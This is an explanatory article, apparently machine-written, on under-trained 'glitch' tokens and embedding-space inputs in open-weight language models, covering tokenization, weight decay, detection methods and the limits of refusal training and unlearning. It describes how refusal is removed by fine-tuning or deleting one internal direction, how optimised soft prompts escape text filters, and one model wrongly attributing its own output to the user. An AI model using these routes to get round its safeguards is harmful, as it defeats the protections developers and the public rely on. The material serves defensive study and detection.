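# Under-trained tokens and embedding-space inputs as weaknesses in the safeguards of open-weight language models

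## How text becomes vectors, and where safeguards act

Under-trained tokens and embedding-space inputs are two kinds of input that can take a language model outside the range on which its developers trained it to behave safely. A language model is a program that continues text by computing how probable each possible next piece is, picking one, and repeating. Chat assistants are language models with further training. All of these models calculate with vectors, which are lists of numbers, so they first use a table to convert typed text into vectors. An under-trained token is an entry in this table that rarely or never appeared in training. An embedding-space input bypasses the table because someone running the model on their own machine supplies the vectors directly.

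Under-trained tokens and embedding-space inputs matter most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and change. The safety of these models rests largely on training with ordinary text, which taught them to decline harmful requests or tried to remove dangerous knowledge from them.

### From a word to a vector

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Most recent leading models use byte-pair encoding for this, according to *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025). Gage published the method in 1994 to compress data, and *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to language. Translation systems of the time had vocabularies of perhaps 30,000 to 50,000 words and handled other words poorly. A vocabulary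 of word pieces solves this because rare words can be built from them.

To build the vocabulary, the algorithm splits every word of a corpus into characters and counts adjacent pairs. It joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, records the merge as a rule, and counts again. The finished vocabulary holds the starting characters plus one entry for each merge. Sennrich and colleagues give a toy corpus of the four words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", which has eleven distinct characters, including a marker for the end of a word. Four merges then join "r" to the end marker, "l" to "o", "lo" to "w", and "e" to the marked "r", bringing the vocabulary to fifteen entries. "Lower" does not occur in the corpus, but applying the same merges in the same order splits it into two known tokens, "low" and "er".

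Each token has a number, its token ID. If the fifteen entries are numbered in order of creation, "low" is 14 and "er" is 15, so "lower" becomes the pair 14, 15. Real vocabularies work the same way but are larger and usually built up from bytes instead of letters. Their entries are whatever strings the merges produced, which need not be words. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 50,257 tokens, "Hello world" becomes 15496, 995 (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025, *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*). With a space in front, "Hello" is a different token, 18435, according to the documentation of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and the software to run them.

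The tokenizer applies its merges in a fixed order, so a given string always produces the same tokens and the user can't choose a different split. Land and Bartolo (2024) stress in *Fishing for Magikarp* that developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model and on a smaller dataset. Some entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary may therefore never appear in the model's training text.

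A token ID serves only as a lookup key into the input embedding matrix, which has one row per token. That row is the token's embedding. For "lower", the model fetches rows 14 and 15. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, calls the matrix E and gives it |V| rows, where |V| is the vocabulary size, and d columns. The numbers in the rows are weights, which training adjusts along with the model's other weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, and each vector has 2,880 numbers.

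The vectors then pass through a transformer, a stack of blocks that may have from a dozen to a hundred or so layers. In each block, attention brings in information from earlier positions, a small network processes the result, and the block adds its output to the running vector. By the top of the stack, the vector that began as the embedding of "er" has become a prediction of what follows "lower". A second matrix U, called the output embedding or unembedding matrix, converts this final vector h into one score per vocabulary entry, u = hU, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

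### Tied and untied embeddings

The two matrices have the same shape once one is transposed, so a designer can use the same numbers for both by setting U = Eᵀ, which is called tying the embeddings. Tying is no longer the more common choice among large models, though Jurafsky and Martin describe it that way. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 family ties embeddings in models of up to 4 billion parameters and keeps two matrices from 8 billion upwards. It also lists Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 as untied. Smaller models such as Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 still tie their embeddings, as *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) records, because the saving in parameters is worthwhile at that size. The gpt-oss models must be untied, because OpenAI counts 1.16 billion parameters for embedding and unembedding together,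 and one matrix of 201,088 by 2,880 holds only about 0.58 billion.

The input vector of a token that never occurs in training depends on whether the model is tied, meaning that it uses the same row for a token's input and output vectors. In an untied model, an input row receives a learning signal only when its token appears in the text. Otherwise, Land and Bartolo explain, the row stays near its starting value, or drifts towards zero if the developers apply weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. The model scores the whole vocabulary at every step, so training keeps lowering the scores of tokens that are never the right answer, which moves their output rows in a similar direction. In a tied model, the shared row receives these updates.

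The output role generally seems to dominate the shared matrix. Lopardo and colleagues compared two training runs of OLMo-1B, a small research model, one tied and one untied. After fitting a linear map between the matrices, they found that the tied matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the untied model's output matrix and 0.525 with its input matrix. The two runs also used different versions of the training data, so tying was not the only difference. In an untied model, training therefore barely changes the input vector of a token it never encounters. In a tied model, training does shape that vector, but for its role in the output.

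### What an open-weight release hands over

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets both embedding matrices and every block between them, normally with the tokenizer and enough code to run the model. They usually do not get the training data or training code, which is why the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes open-weight from open-source models. With the weights, they can read any vector at any point in the computation. They can also calculate gradients, which measure how a small change to any number, including the numbers in an input vector, would change the output.

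A company that hosts its own model can screen prompts and answers, watch for abuse, close accounts and patch faults for all users at once, but none of these safeguards come with downloaded weights. OpenAI warns in the gpt-oss card that developers may need to add safeguards to match those in its hosted products, and that after release it can neither add mitigations nor revoke access. Guard models, which are separate classifiers that check the text going in and coming out, remain useful where somebody deploys them, but *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) points out that they cannot stop a person from altering the weights. A person running a private copy can also leave the guard model out, so any protection meant to stay with the downloaded model has to be in the weights.

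### Refusal training and unlearning

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. It adjusts the weights so that requests the model registers as harmful lead to refusals, but it leaves the knowledge needed to answer them in place. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, say this is why a small fine-tuning run, or an edit that deletes a single direction from the model's internal vectors, can remove refusal. In a harmless demonstration, they trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions such as "What is the capital of Canada?", and both refused all 159 test questions. They then had a much smaller model propose candidate answers and asked the refusing models about each candidate, yes or no. When the right answer was among the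 candidates, the refusing models picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the unaltered model. The method was no use as an attack, because the small model's own majority answer was right slightly more often across all 159 questions (85.2% against 83.7%), but the result suggests that most of the knowledge survived refusal training.

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model while leaving its other abilities intact. If it works, an attacker who gets past a refusal finds little of that knowledge. One widely tested method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that its internal vectors for text on the target subject move towards a fixed random direction, while its vectors for other text stay close to the originals. It changes weights in the blocks that process the subject. Experiments have to establish whether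 the knowledge is gone afterwards or only harder to reach, and the results so far are poor. When Proud and Fram applied RMU to geography at the deepest layer they tried, the models' accuracy at ranking the correct completion fell to between 0.47 and 0.60, yet the models still picked out the true answer for every fact tested when asked yes-or-no questions. All 24 of their geography configurations also exceeded the limits on damage to other abilities. Editing a single layer removed Perl programming more cleanly, but training on eight examples was enough to restore at least half of the lost performance. None of the methods they tried removed a capability both selectively and durably. They used models of at most 8 billion parameters and harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, so the finding may not carry over unchanged to larger models.

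Breaking a model's refusal therefore restores an ability that nobody had tried to remove, while breaking its unlearning shows that the removal was incomplete.

### Five levels of access

The ways a person can attack either safeguard depend on which parts of the computation they can reach. The table orders these parts from the outside of the model inwards. Here, an operator is whoever controls the program that serves a model to others. An operator who serves an open-weight model also has the model's files, and can do anything in the last column by using them outside that program.

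| Level | What a person can set | User of a hosted chat service | Operator of a server | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Text | The wording of the prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Token IDs | Any sequence of vocabulary entries, including sequences that no text produces | Normally no, since the service runs the tokenizer | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Embeddings | The vectors that enter the first block | No | If the serving program accepts vectors | Yes |
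| 4. Internal activations | The vectors passing between and inside blocks | No | If the serving program exposes them | Yes |
| 5. Weights | The parameters themselves | No, though some companies sell limited fine-tuning | If the operator has the files or a fine-tuning function | Yes |

Changes at levels 4 and 5 count as tampering. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) makes the same division between latent-space attacks, which modify a model's hidden activations, and weight-space attacks, which fine-tune the model on a limited number of examples.

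Under-trained tokens belong to level 1, because many of them are strings that anybody can type into a chat window. One example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which set earlier GPT models off on unrelated tangents. Land and Bartolo treat separately some "unreachable" tokens that no text produces, and those need level 2. Embedding-space inputs belong to level 3. The person changes only the input and leaves the weights as they are. The input is often a short run of vectors found by optimisation, which researchers call a soft prompt. These vectors need not correspond to any text, so a filter that checks prompt text has nothing to check.

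Under-trained tokens and embedding-space inputs can both give a model vectors that its training covered poorly or not at all. Ordinary text can deliver only 201,088 different vectors to the first block of gpt-oss-120b, one for each row of its embedding matrix, out of all the points in a 2,880-dimensional space. Training used some of those rows constantly and others perhaps never, and it used no points between them. The transformer will still compute an output for any vector it receives. Does safety learned on ordinary token sequences hold for vectors that training never covered?

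Models refuse harmful requests in wordings that no training example contained, which gives some reason to hope that they will also refuse when the input includes unfamiliar vectors. But a new wording only rearranges familiar vectors, so it is a different kind of novelty. Land and Bartolo warn that under-trained tokens might make guardrails easier to get around by pushing a model "beyond its trained distribution". An under-trained token has one fixed vector, so the attacker can only choose whether to use it. At level 3 the attacker can choose any vector, with gradients to guide the choice, so a model could well withstand every under-trained token in its vocabulary and still fail against a vector designed for the attack.

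## Under-trained tokens and glitch tokens: causes and definitions

### The " SolidGoldMagikarp" discovery

The best-known under-trained tokens were discovered by accident. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, were developing a way to find the prompt that makes a chosen completion most likely. Their method relies on tokens with related meanings having similar embeddings. To see how far this holds, they clustered the embeddings of the GPT vocabulary and looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster. The same few strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", and they were unrelated to the other tokens in their clusters. Many of them were among the tokens closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the shortest vectors.

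Rumbelow and Watkins learned little about the strings from web searches, so they asked ChatGPT about them. When told to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT output "distribute". It replaced " TheNitromeFan" with "182" and " guiActiveUn" with "reception", and these errors were the same over many attempts. An earlier OpenAI model, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, was more erratic. Its replies included claims not to have heard, unrelated words spelled out letter by letter, and insults. Some replies also changed from run to run at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable token and so should produce the same output each time. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several continuations were almost equally probable, so tiny rounding errors determined which one was picked.

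They then asked the GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary. It failed on a few thousand, which they gave to ChatGPT in lists of 50. ChatGPT failed to repeat 374 of them. About 133 of these were "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The confused ones were mostly pieces of familiar words that rarely appear alone. For example, ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website" and "ignty" as "sovereignty".

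SolidGoldMagikarp was a Reddit username. Several of the other strings were usernames from a Reddit forum where members count upwards one post at a time. Willison, in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, suggests that " davidjl" comes from the user davidjl123, who made 163,477 posts there. Others look like leftovers from online shop software and computer game logs. Text like this can repeat an odd string thousands of times, often enough for byte-pair encoding to make it a token.

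Rumbelow and Watkins proposed, as a partial explanation, that OpenAI built the tokenizer on text that included such pages but trained the models on text that mostly left them out. OpenAI's GPT-2 paper mentions no separate corpus for the tokenizer, so for GPT-2 the mismatch is inferred from the odd tokens.

OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, but models from other developers have the same weakness. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) relays a test in which two Chinese open-weight models were told to repeat " Nameeee" and responded as if it were an emoji or a mathematical expression.

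### How training leaves a token behind

*Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) traces the erratic behaviour of " SolidGoldMagikarp" to poor training, in which rare tokens receive too few updates. If a model has separate input and output embeddings, the input embedding of a token that never appears in the training data changes only through weight decay, by an amount that is easy to calculate.

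In the usual form of weight decay, each training step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay strength. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay strength of 0.1, each step multiplies an unused embedding row by 0.99997. The row keeps about 74% of its original length after 10,000 steps and 5% after 100,000. Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run, which slows the shrinking. If the average rate were half as high, 22% would remain after 100,000 steps. Rows in regular use shrink by the same factor at every step, but gradient updates rebuild them. An unused row keeps only its random starting direction, and the blocks above it are never trained to process it.

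Developers apply weight decay to embeddings in different ways, so the size of untrained rows varies between models. Land and Bartolo report that in OLMo v1.7, an open research model, decay applies to the whole embedding matrix and leaves untrained rows near zero. In OLMo v1, it did not apply to the embeddings. In the open models GPT-NeoX and Pythia, it applies only to weights that a training step has used, so untrained rows stay small but don't shrink to zero. Land and Bartolo suspect that this choice also affects how well a model learns rare tokens, but they knew of no systematic comparison in recent models.

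The embedding rows of tokens absent from the training data end up close to one another, either because weight decay shrinks them or, in a tied model, because their role in the output layer moves them together. This may explain why the strange tokens lay near the average embedding, for which Rumbelow and Watkins had no good explanation.

A token that is rare but not absent can still cause trouble. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* gives occurrence counts of 0 for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan", but 29 for " petertodd" and 125 for its fragment "ertodd", both of which are on Rumbelow and Watkins's list of strange tokens. A token that occurs 29 times in the training text gets a gradient for its input row in at most 29 steps per pass through the data, while weight decay can act on that row in all the remaining steps. Nobody has established how many occurrences a token needs to stop being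 under-trained, and a single number would probably not suit every model.

### Where under-trained tokens come from

Some vocabulary entries could never have appeared in normal text. Most text uses the UTF-8 encoding, which uses only 243 of the 256 possible byte values, so a tokenizer that includes all 256 as tokens has 13 that no valid text contains. Land and Bartolo found that the tokenizers of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral also have redundant byte tokens for ordinary letters that already have their own tokens.

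Byte-pair encoding also leaves fragments behind, because it keeps the token from every intermediate merge. For example, it had to create " TheNitrome" before it could create " TheNitromeFan". Once the longer token exists, the tokenizer produces the shorter one only where "Fan" does not follow. Their IDs are 42089 and 42090, so the algorithm created one directly after the other. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* takes such closeness as a sign that the fragment hardly ever occurred outside the longer token. A fragment can be under-trained even when the full string is common. Land and Bartolo give the example of a Japanese model with a token for the name of Waseda University minus its first character.

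Special tokens are markers that developers add by hand, for instance to pad a text to a fixed length or to reserve a place for later use. Many are untrained on purpose. A few that should be untrained show signs of training, probably because tutorials and code about language models contain the markers as plain text.

Land and Bartolo call a token unreachable if turning it into text and tokenizing that text again gives a different ID. Cohere's Command R has over 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens that were added by hand, and all of them look untrained. OLMo has more than 200 unreachable tokens made of spaces and line breaks, but many of these were used in training. Land and Bartolo attribute this partly to a later change in the tokenizer software, so a token that is unreachable now may still have been used in training.

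A single document can be enough to create an under-trained token. The developers of the code model StarCoder2 published its tokenizer's training data, so Land and Bartolo could trace individual tokens to their sources. One Java file that demonstrates very long variable names produced several tokens of run-together filler Latin, and a list of solutions to a word game produced several in Swiss German. *From Where Words Come* (2026) finds that variable names and their parts make up 44% of the under-trained tokens in the 3-billion-parameter StarCoder2, and argues that the tokenizer is overfitted to a few large code repositories. In CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder, two other code models with larger vocabularies, most under-trained tokens are non-Latin words and characters.

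### Borrowed tokenizers

If a mismatch between the tokenizer's and the model's training corpora causes under-training, models with borrowed tokenizers should have more under-trained tokens than models whose developers built a tokenizer on the training data. Land and Bartolo's results provide a rough check. For each model, they tested the 2% of tokens whose embeddings looked most suspicious, excluding unreachable tokens and incomplete characters. They counted a token as confirmed under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1% in each of three prompts designed to make repeating it the obvious continuation. The vocabulary shares in the table are calculated from their counts.

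| Model | Tokenizer | Embeddings | Confirmed tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | Its own | Tied | 49 | 0.10% |
| GPT-2 XL | Its own | Tied | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | Untied | 200 | 0.40% |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2's | Untied | 103 | 0.20% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Its own | Untied | 10 | 0.02% |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX's | Untied | 14 | 0.03% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | Untied | 178 | 0.35% |

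GPT-NeoX uses a tokenizer built on the Pile, the public text collection the model was also trained on, and has a twentieth as many confirmed under-trained tokens as GPT-J. Pythia, which comes from the same software library, has similar results. OLMo uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer but was trained on different data, and it has nearly as many confirmed under-trained tokens as GPT-J.

This comparison is not a controlled experiment. GPT-2 ties its embeddings, so Land and Bartolo had to choose its candidate tokens with a different measure from the one they used for GPT-J, and GPT-NeoX and OLMo handle weight decay differently. But the same pattern appears with both tokenizers and fits the proposed cause well. Across all the models they tested, Land and Bartolo name the match between tokenizer data and training data as the most important factor apart from vocabulary size.

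### A fact about training and a fact about behaviour

"Under-trained" describes a token's training history, while "glitch" describes how a model behaves when it processes the token. Authors often conflate the two terms. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) defines glitch tokens as vocabulary entries that cause erratic, incoherent or policy-violating output, and attributes them to under-representation in the training corpus. This suggests that under-representation is the only cause of glitch tokens rather than the usual one.

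Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, define glitch tokens by behaviour alone. They test a model on each token by asking it to repeat the token, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and say how many characters it has. The token's glitch score is minus the number of correct answers, or −3 if all three are correct. The threshold is −2, so one wrong answer is enough to make it a glitch token. They applied this test to seven models that share three tokenizers with 182,517 entries in total, and found 7,895 glitch tokens.

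Three of the researchers sorted the wrong answers into five symptoms. The last column of the table gives each symptom's lowest and highest share across the seven models, counting only failures to repeat a token.

| Symptom | Example | Share of repetition failures |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | Llama 2 13B turned "wurden" into "werden", another form of the same German verb | 1.9–27.3% |
| Incapability | GPT-4 declined to repeat an offensive word | 0–1.0% |
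| Hallucinatory completion | GPT-3.5 turned " davidjl" into "justice" | 0.8–15.5% |
| Question repetition | GPT-3.5 returned the stock opening of an answer in place of "BundleOrNil" | 16.2–27.8% |
| Random characters | Mistral 7B returned a row of carets in place of a bracket and other symbols | 29.7–80.2% |

In the spelling task, spelling mistakes were the most frequent symptom in five of the seven models. In the counting task, every failure is classed as a hallucinatory completion, because a wrong number fits none of the other categories. The symptoms also depend on which characters the token contains. Li and colleagues apply the label "random characters" only to tokens without letters, which make up 36 to 48% of the glitch tokens in the three OpenAI models. In the four models with a Llama-type tokenizer, tokens with non-ASCII characters, such as accented letters, are the largest group,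 at 37 to 46% of glitch tokens.

GPT-4's refusal to repeat an offensive word should not count as a glitch under Li and colleagues' own definition, which covers only tasks that the model would not refuse on safety grounds. The refusal looks more like an intended result of refusal training, and nothing about it suggests that the token was rare.

Two other results from the same study show that under-training cannot explain all 7,895 tokens. Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B have the same tokenizer and, according to Li and colleagues, the same training data, so mostly the same tokens should be under-trained in both. Yet their sets of glitch tokens have a similarity of only 34%, with 1,070 tokens in common. Glitch tokens are also too frequent in ordinary text. Li and colleagues found that they made up 3.4%, 2.1% and 2.2% of the text in three widely used collections of instructions and chat logs, averaged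 over the seven models. These collections are not the models' pretraining data, but a token this common in everyday questions and answers is unlikely to have been rare in pretraining. Many of the 7,895 must be common tokens that a model happened to spell or count wrongly.

### How many glitch tokens are there?

Estimates of the share of tokens affected differ by a factor of ten or more. Land and Bartolo typically confirm between 0.1 and 1% of a vocabulary. In *GlitchPatch*, a study of how to repair glitch tokens, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every entry in the vocabularies of ten models. They used the same three tasks as Li and colleagues, under the name GlitchQuiz, and flagged between 11.9% (Qwen3.8-27B) and 19.5% (Mistral-7B) of the entries. The gap is just as wide for closely related models. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B, whereas Tang and colleagues flagged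 22,026 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size.

When Land and Bartolo tested nearly the whole vocabulary of OLMo v1.7, they confirmed 191 under-trained tokens, against 175 from their shortlist of suspicious tokens alone, so the shortlist doesn't explain the difference. They also left out incomplete characters, which Tang and colleagues tested, but Llama 3.1 has only 1,224 of these, too few to explain much of the difference.

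Whether a token is classed as a glitch token depends on the tasks used to test it. Counting letters is hard for a language model because it receives one vector for the whole string and must have learned elsewhere how many characters that vector represents. A model can therefore interpret and use a word correctly but still miscount its letters, and it is unclear whether that error should count as a glitch.

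Tang and colleagues recounted the flagged tokens under stricter definitions. Tokens that fail only the counting task make up 15 to 29% of the flagged set, depending on the model. They argue that these failures mostly come from particular tokens rather than a general weakness at counting, because at least 80 to 88% of each vocabulary passes the task. But a general weakness could still affect some strings more than others, since long or unusual ones are harder to count. Their figures allow a better test, because Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 each come in two sizes that share a vocabulary, so both sizes are tested on the same strings.

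| Model | Fails to repeat | Repeats but cannot spell | Fails only at counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11,733 | 4,846 | 5,447 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10,049 | 3,439 | 2,390 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 23,464 | 11,688 | 13,135 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21,740 | 7,820 | 6,485 |

Counting-only failures drop by 56% from the smaller to the larger Llama model and by 51% between the two Gemma models, while failures to repeat drop by only 14% and 7%. This suggests that the counting task largely measures how capable the model is, while the repetition task depends more on the token. Repetition may also depend partly on the model, since a larger one may learn more from the few examples of a rare token. Still, if a model can repeat and spell a token but not count it, there is little reason to suspect a fault in the token's embedding.

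Even without the spelling and counting tests, GlitchQuiz flags more tokens than Land and Bartolo do, with 6.8 to 9.6% of each vocabulary failing the repetition test. The remaining difference probably comes from how strict the tests are. GlitchQuiz prompts a model once and requires an exact match, so a model that completes "bsite" to "website" fails. Land and Bartolo show the model the token repeatedly and confirm it as under-trained only if the model still gives it almost no chance of coming next. They acknowledge that some tokens they reject can cause wrong behaviour in normal use.

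Tang and colleagues offer some evidence that their broader set of tokens causes problems in practice. They sampled 2,000 flagged tokens from each of five models and gave the models three tasks closer to real use: answering a question about the string, copying it exactly, and completing it as a name in program code. The models failed at least one task for 70.7% of the tokens. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the same models fail these tasks with normal tokens, since copying and code completion can go wrong for other reasons.

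A prevalence figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it. Land and Bartolo's range is a reasonable estimate of how many tokens are both severely under-trained and almost impossible for the model to produce. The GlitchQuiz figure includes every token that causes at least one error on simple questions about text, most of which need not be rare.

### Cases that fit badly

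Whether a token is a glitch token depends on the model as well as the string, so a list made for one model can be wrong for another, even if they share a vocabulary. Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" for GPT-J and Phi-2, which reuse GPT-2's tokenizer, but not for GPT-2 itself. They attribute the difference to the training data of GPT-J and Phi-2, which was further removed from the tokenizer's data. GPT-2's tied embeddings or the strictness of the test may also play a part.

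A token can also be well trained as an input but untrained as an output. AI21's Jamba model, for example, has a special token that marks the beginning of a text. Its embedding shows clear signs of training, yet the model gave it a probability of about one in a hundred million in Land and Bartolo's test. Correct training should produce this result, because a start marker normally appears only in the input and is never the right continuation, but a repetition test alone would flag the token as under-trained.

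In 2026, users found "glitch text" in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to the forum post *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a short everyday phrase followed by a dash can make the model write what looks like a user's message, as if it were continuing an unfinished document. This is how a base model behaves, meaning a language model that hasn't yet been trained to be an assistant. When asked where the text came from, Claude attributes it to the user's prompt. Attempts to reproduce the effect had mixed results. One commenter got it about 70% of the time after correcting the type of dash, and another failed in more than 30 attempts in the chat application but succeeded through the developer interface. A third suggested that the model confuses the user's role with its own, which fits the symptoms but is unconfirmed. Tang and colleagues cite the post as a sign that glitch tokens persist in current models,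 but nothing in it points to a faulty vocabulary entry, since the words are common and the effect depends on their combination and setting.

Combinations of tokens can also cause failures. Byte-level byte-pair encoding ignores character boundaries. A Japanese character takes three bytes, so one token may end with the first two and another may begin with the third. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, call these incomplete tokens. They built pairs of them that form valid text but mix two writing systems, so training is very unlikely to have included the pair. To rule out under-training of the individual tokens, they ranked each vocabulary with Land and Bartolo's embedding measures and used only the better-trained half. They counted a failure only if the model could not repeat the resulting phrase in any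 of four differently worded requests. For comparison, they also tested pairs of complete tokens with similar rankings, and the original phrases split so that no token crossed a character boundary.

| Model | Incomplete pairs that fail | Comparison pairs that fail | Same phrases, split at character edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
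| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

In four of the five models, the same text causes far fewer failures when it is split into different tokens. The tokenizer would never produce that split itself, and the longer sequence should, if anything, have been harder for the models. The phrases themselves were therefore not the main obstacle for these four models. Jang and colleagues could not explain why Command R is an exception, although they note that its vocabulary is about twice as large as the others. They chose the better-trained half by ranking embeddings rather than counting occurrences, so a few of the tokens may be rarer than their rankings suggest. That would not explain the difference, since the comparison tokens had almost the same rankings.

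Neither token in such a pair is under-trained by this measure, and a search that examines one vocabulary entry at a time would miss both. Only the sequence is new to the model, but that can be enough to make it fail to repeat its input.

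## Finding under-trained tokens in a vocabulary

A large vocabulary can have a quarter of a million entries, and developers seldom publish how often each one occurred in training. Anyone looking for under-trained tokens therefore has to infer which they are from the model's weights or from how it responds to prompts containing them. Land and Bartolo use both kinds of evidence. They check the tokenizer, rank the tokens by a score calculated from the embeddings, and then prompt the model with the most suspicious ones. Several later detectors rely more on the model's behaviour or its internal activity.

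### Checking the tokenizer

This step needs only the tokenizer. Land and Bartolo set aside unreachable tokens and fragments of characters, because neither can easily be put into a text prompt. They list special tokens separately.

The check also finds faults unrelated to training. Gemma's special tokens for HTML tags were unreachable because the software split the tags up before it could match them, and Google's developers released a fix after Land and Bartolo reported the problem. StarCoder2 has no token for one byte value that valid UTF-8 can contain, so its tokenizer replaces that byte with the end-of-document marker. A search of the embeddings would not find this fault, because the missing token has no embedding.

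### Indicators in the weights

For an untied model, the indicator is the norm, or vector length, of the token's input row. Because weight decay shrinks the rows of unused tokens, Land and Bartolo sort the vocabulary by norm and treat the tokens with the shortest rows as the most likely to be under-trained. OLMo v1 had no weight decay on its embeddings, so the search has to use the output matrix instead.

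For a tied model, Land and Bartolo look at the direction of the shared row rather than its length. Unused rows end up pointing in similar directions because of how the training loss works. Let h be the final vector at some position in the text, eᵢ the output row of token i, and pᵢ the probability the model gives to that token. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token. Its gradient with respect to eᵢ is (pᵢ − yᵢ)h, where yᵢ is 1 if token i is the correct one and 0 otherwise. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the row therefore changes by

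−η(pᵢ − yᵢ)h.

For a token that never occurs, yᵢ is always 0, so every update is −ηpᵢh and moves the row slightly away from h. Over training, these updates add up to −η Σ pᵢh, summed over all positions in the text. The vectors h are the same for every token, and only the probabilities differ. Unused tokens typically start with small random rows, so the model gives them similar probabilities and their sums are nearly the same. Their rows therefore move in nearly the same direction, away from the average final vector. A token that does occur is also pulled towards h wherever it is the correct next token, and those positions differ from token to token.

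Land and Bartolo also suggest that the model learns a constant component in its final vectors, which produces a very low score for all the unused rows at once when multiplied by their shared direction. They describe their account of the output matrix as a working hypothesis.

To use the shared direction, they need some tokens that are almost certainly unused. Suitable ones include placeholders reserved for later use, bytes that never occur in valid text, and spare rows in matrices that are larger than the vocabulary. They average the output rows of these tokens to get a reference vector r, and calculate each token's cosine distance from it:

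C(eᵢ, r) = 1 − (eᵢ · r) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖r‖).

A distance of 0 means the two vectors point the same way, and a distance of 1 means they are at right angles. Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions and the reference was (1, 0). A suspect token with the row (0.9, 0.1) has a length of about 0.906, so its cosine similarity to the reference is 0.9/0.906, or 0.994, and its distance is 0.006. An ordinary token with the row (0.2, 0.8) has a length of about 0.825 and a similarity of 0.243, so its distance is 0.757. The suspect token would be near the top of the list, far above the ordinary one. Length does not affect the result, so (0.09, 0.01) would have the same distance as (0.9, 0.1).

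All the rows of a matrix may share a direction, as Land and Bartolo noticed in the Gemma models. A component common to every row raises or lowers all the scores equally, so it does not affect the model's predictions, but it makes ordinary rows look more like the reference. They tried removing it by subtracting the average row or by deleting the direction in which the rows vary most. Neither correction consistently improved the results, and they kept the simple formula. For Gemma 2B, subtracting the average row raised the number of confirmed tokens from 3,161 to 3,310, while deleting the direction lowered it to 2,889. For GPT-2 Medium, the number was 49 with or without either correction.

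*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* proposes another way to analyze the output matrix, by splitting it into directions and ranking them by strength. In the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, some strong directions correspond to groups of ethically concerning words, which the paper attributes to over-representation in the training data. It suggests that other directions may overlap with the embedding anomalies of glitch tokens, but this is untested. If they do overlap, the method could add a check that does not require running the model.

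### The verification test

The indicators rank tokens but don't provide a natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo prompt the model with the most suspicious 2%. One of their three prompts shows about twenty identical trials of a device that repeats its input. Another imitates a conversation in which an assistant begins its answer by quoting the string it was asked about. The third repeats the string many times.

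The model continues each prompt by three tokens. Land and Bartolo record the tested token's probability at each position and keep the highest value from all three prompts. They confirm the token as under-trained only if this maximum is below 1%. The prompts differ in quotation marks and spacing, because a model may otherwise produce the same word without its leading space and appear to fail. None of the prompts requires a chat model, so the test also works on base models.

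The test is strict about which tokens it counts as under-trained. A token passes as normal if the model gives it a probability of 2% in just one prompt, even if the model would almost always output something else. The test can also wrongly flag well-trained tokens. Start-of-text markers such as Jamba's fail it, and a model with a strong preference for English may translate a foreign word instead of repeating it. Land and Bartolo consider the indicator more reliable than the prompts in such cases.

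### Validation on OLMo

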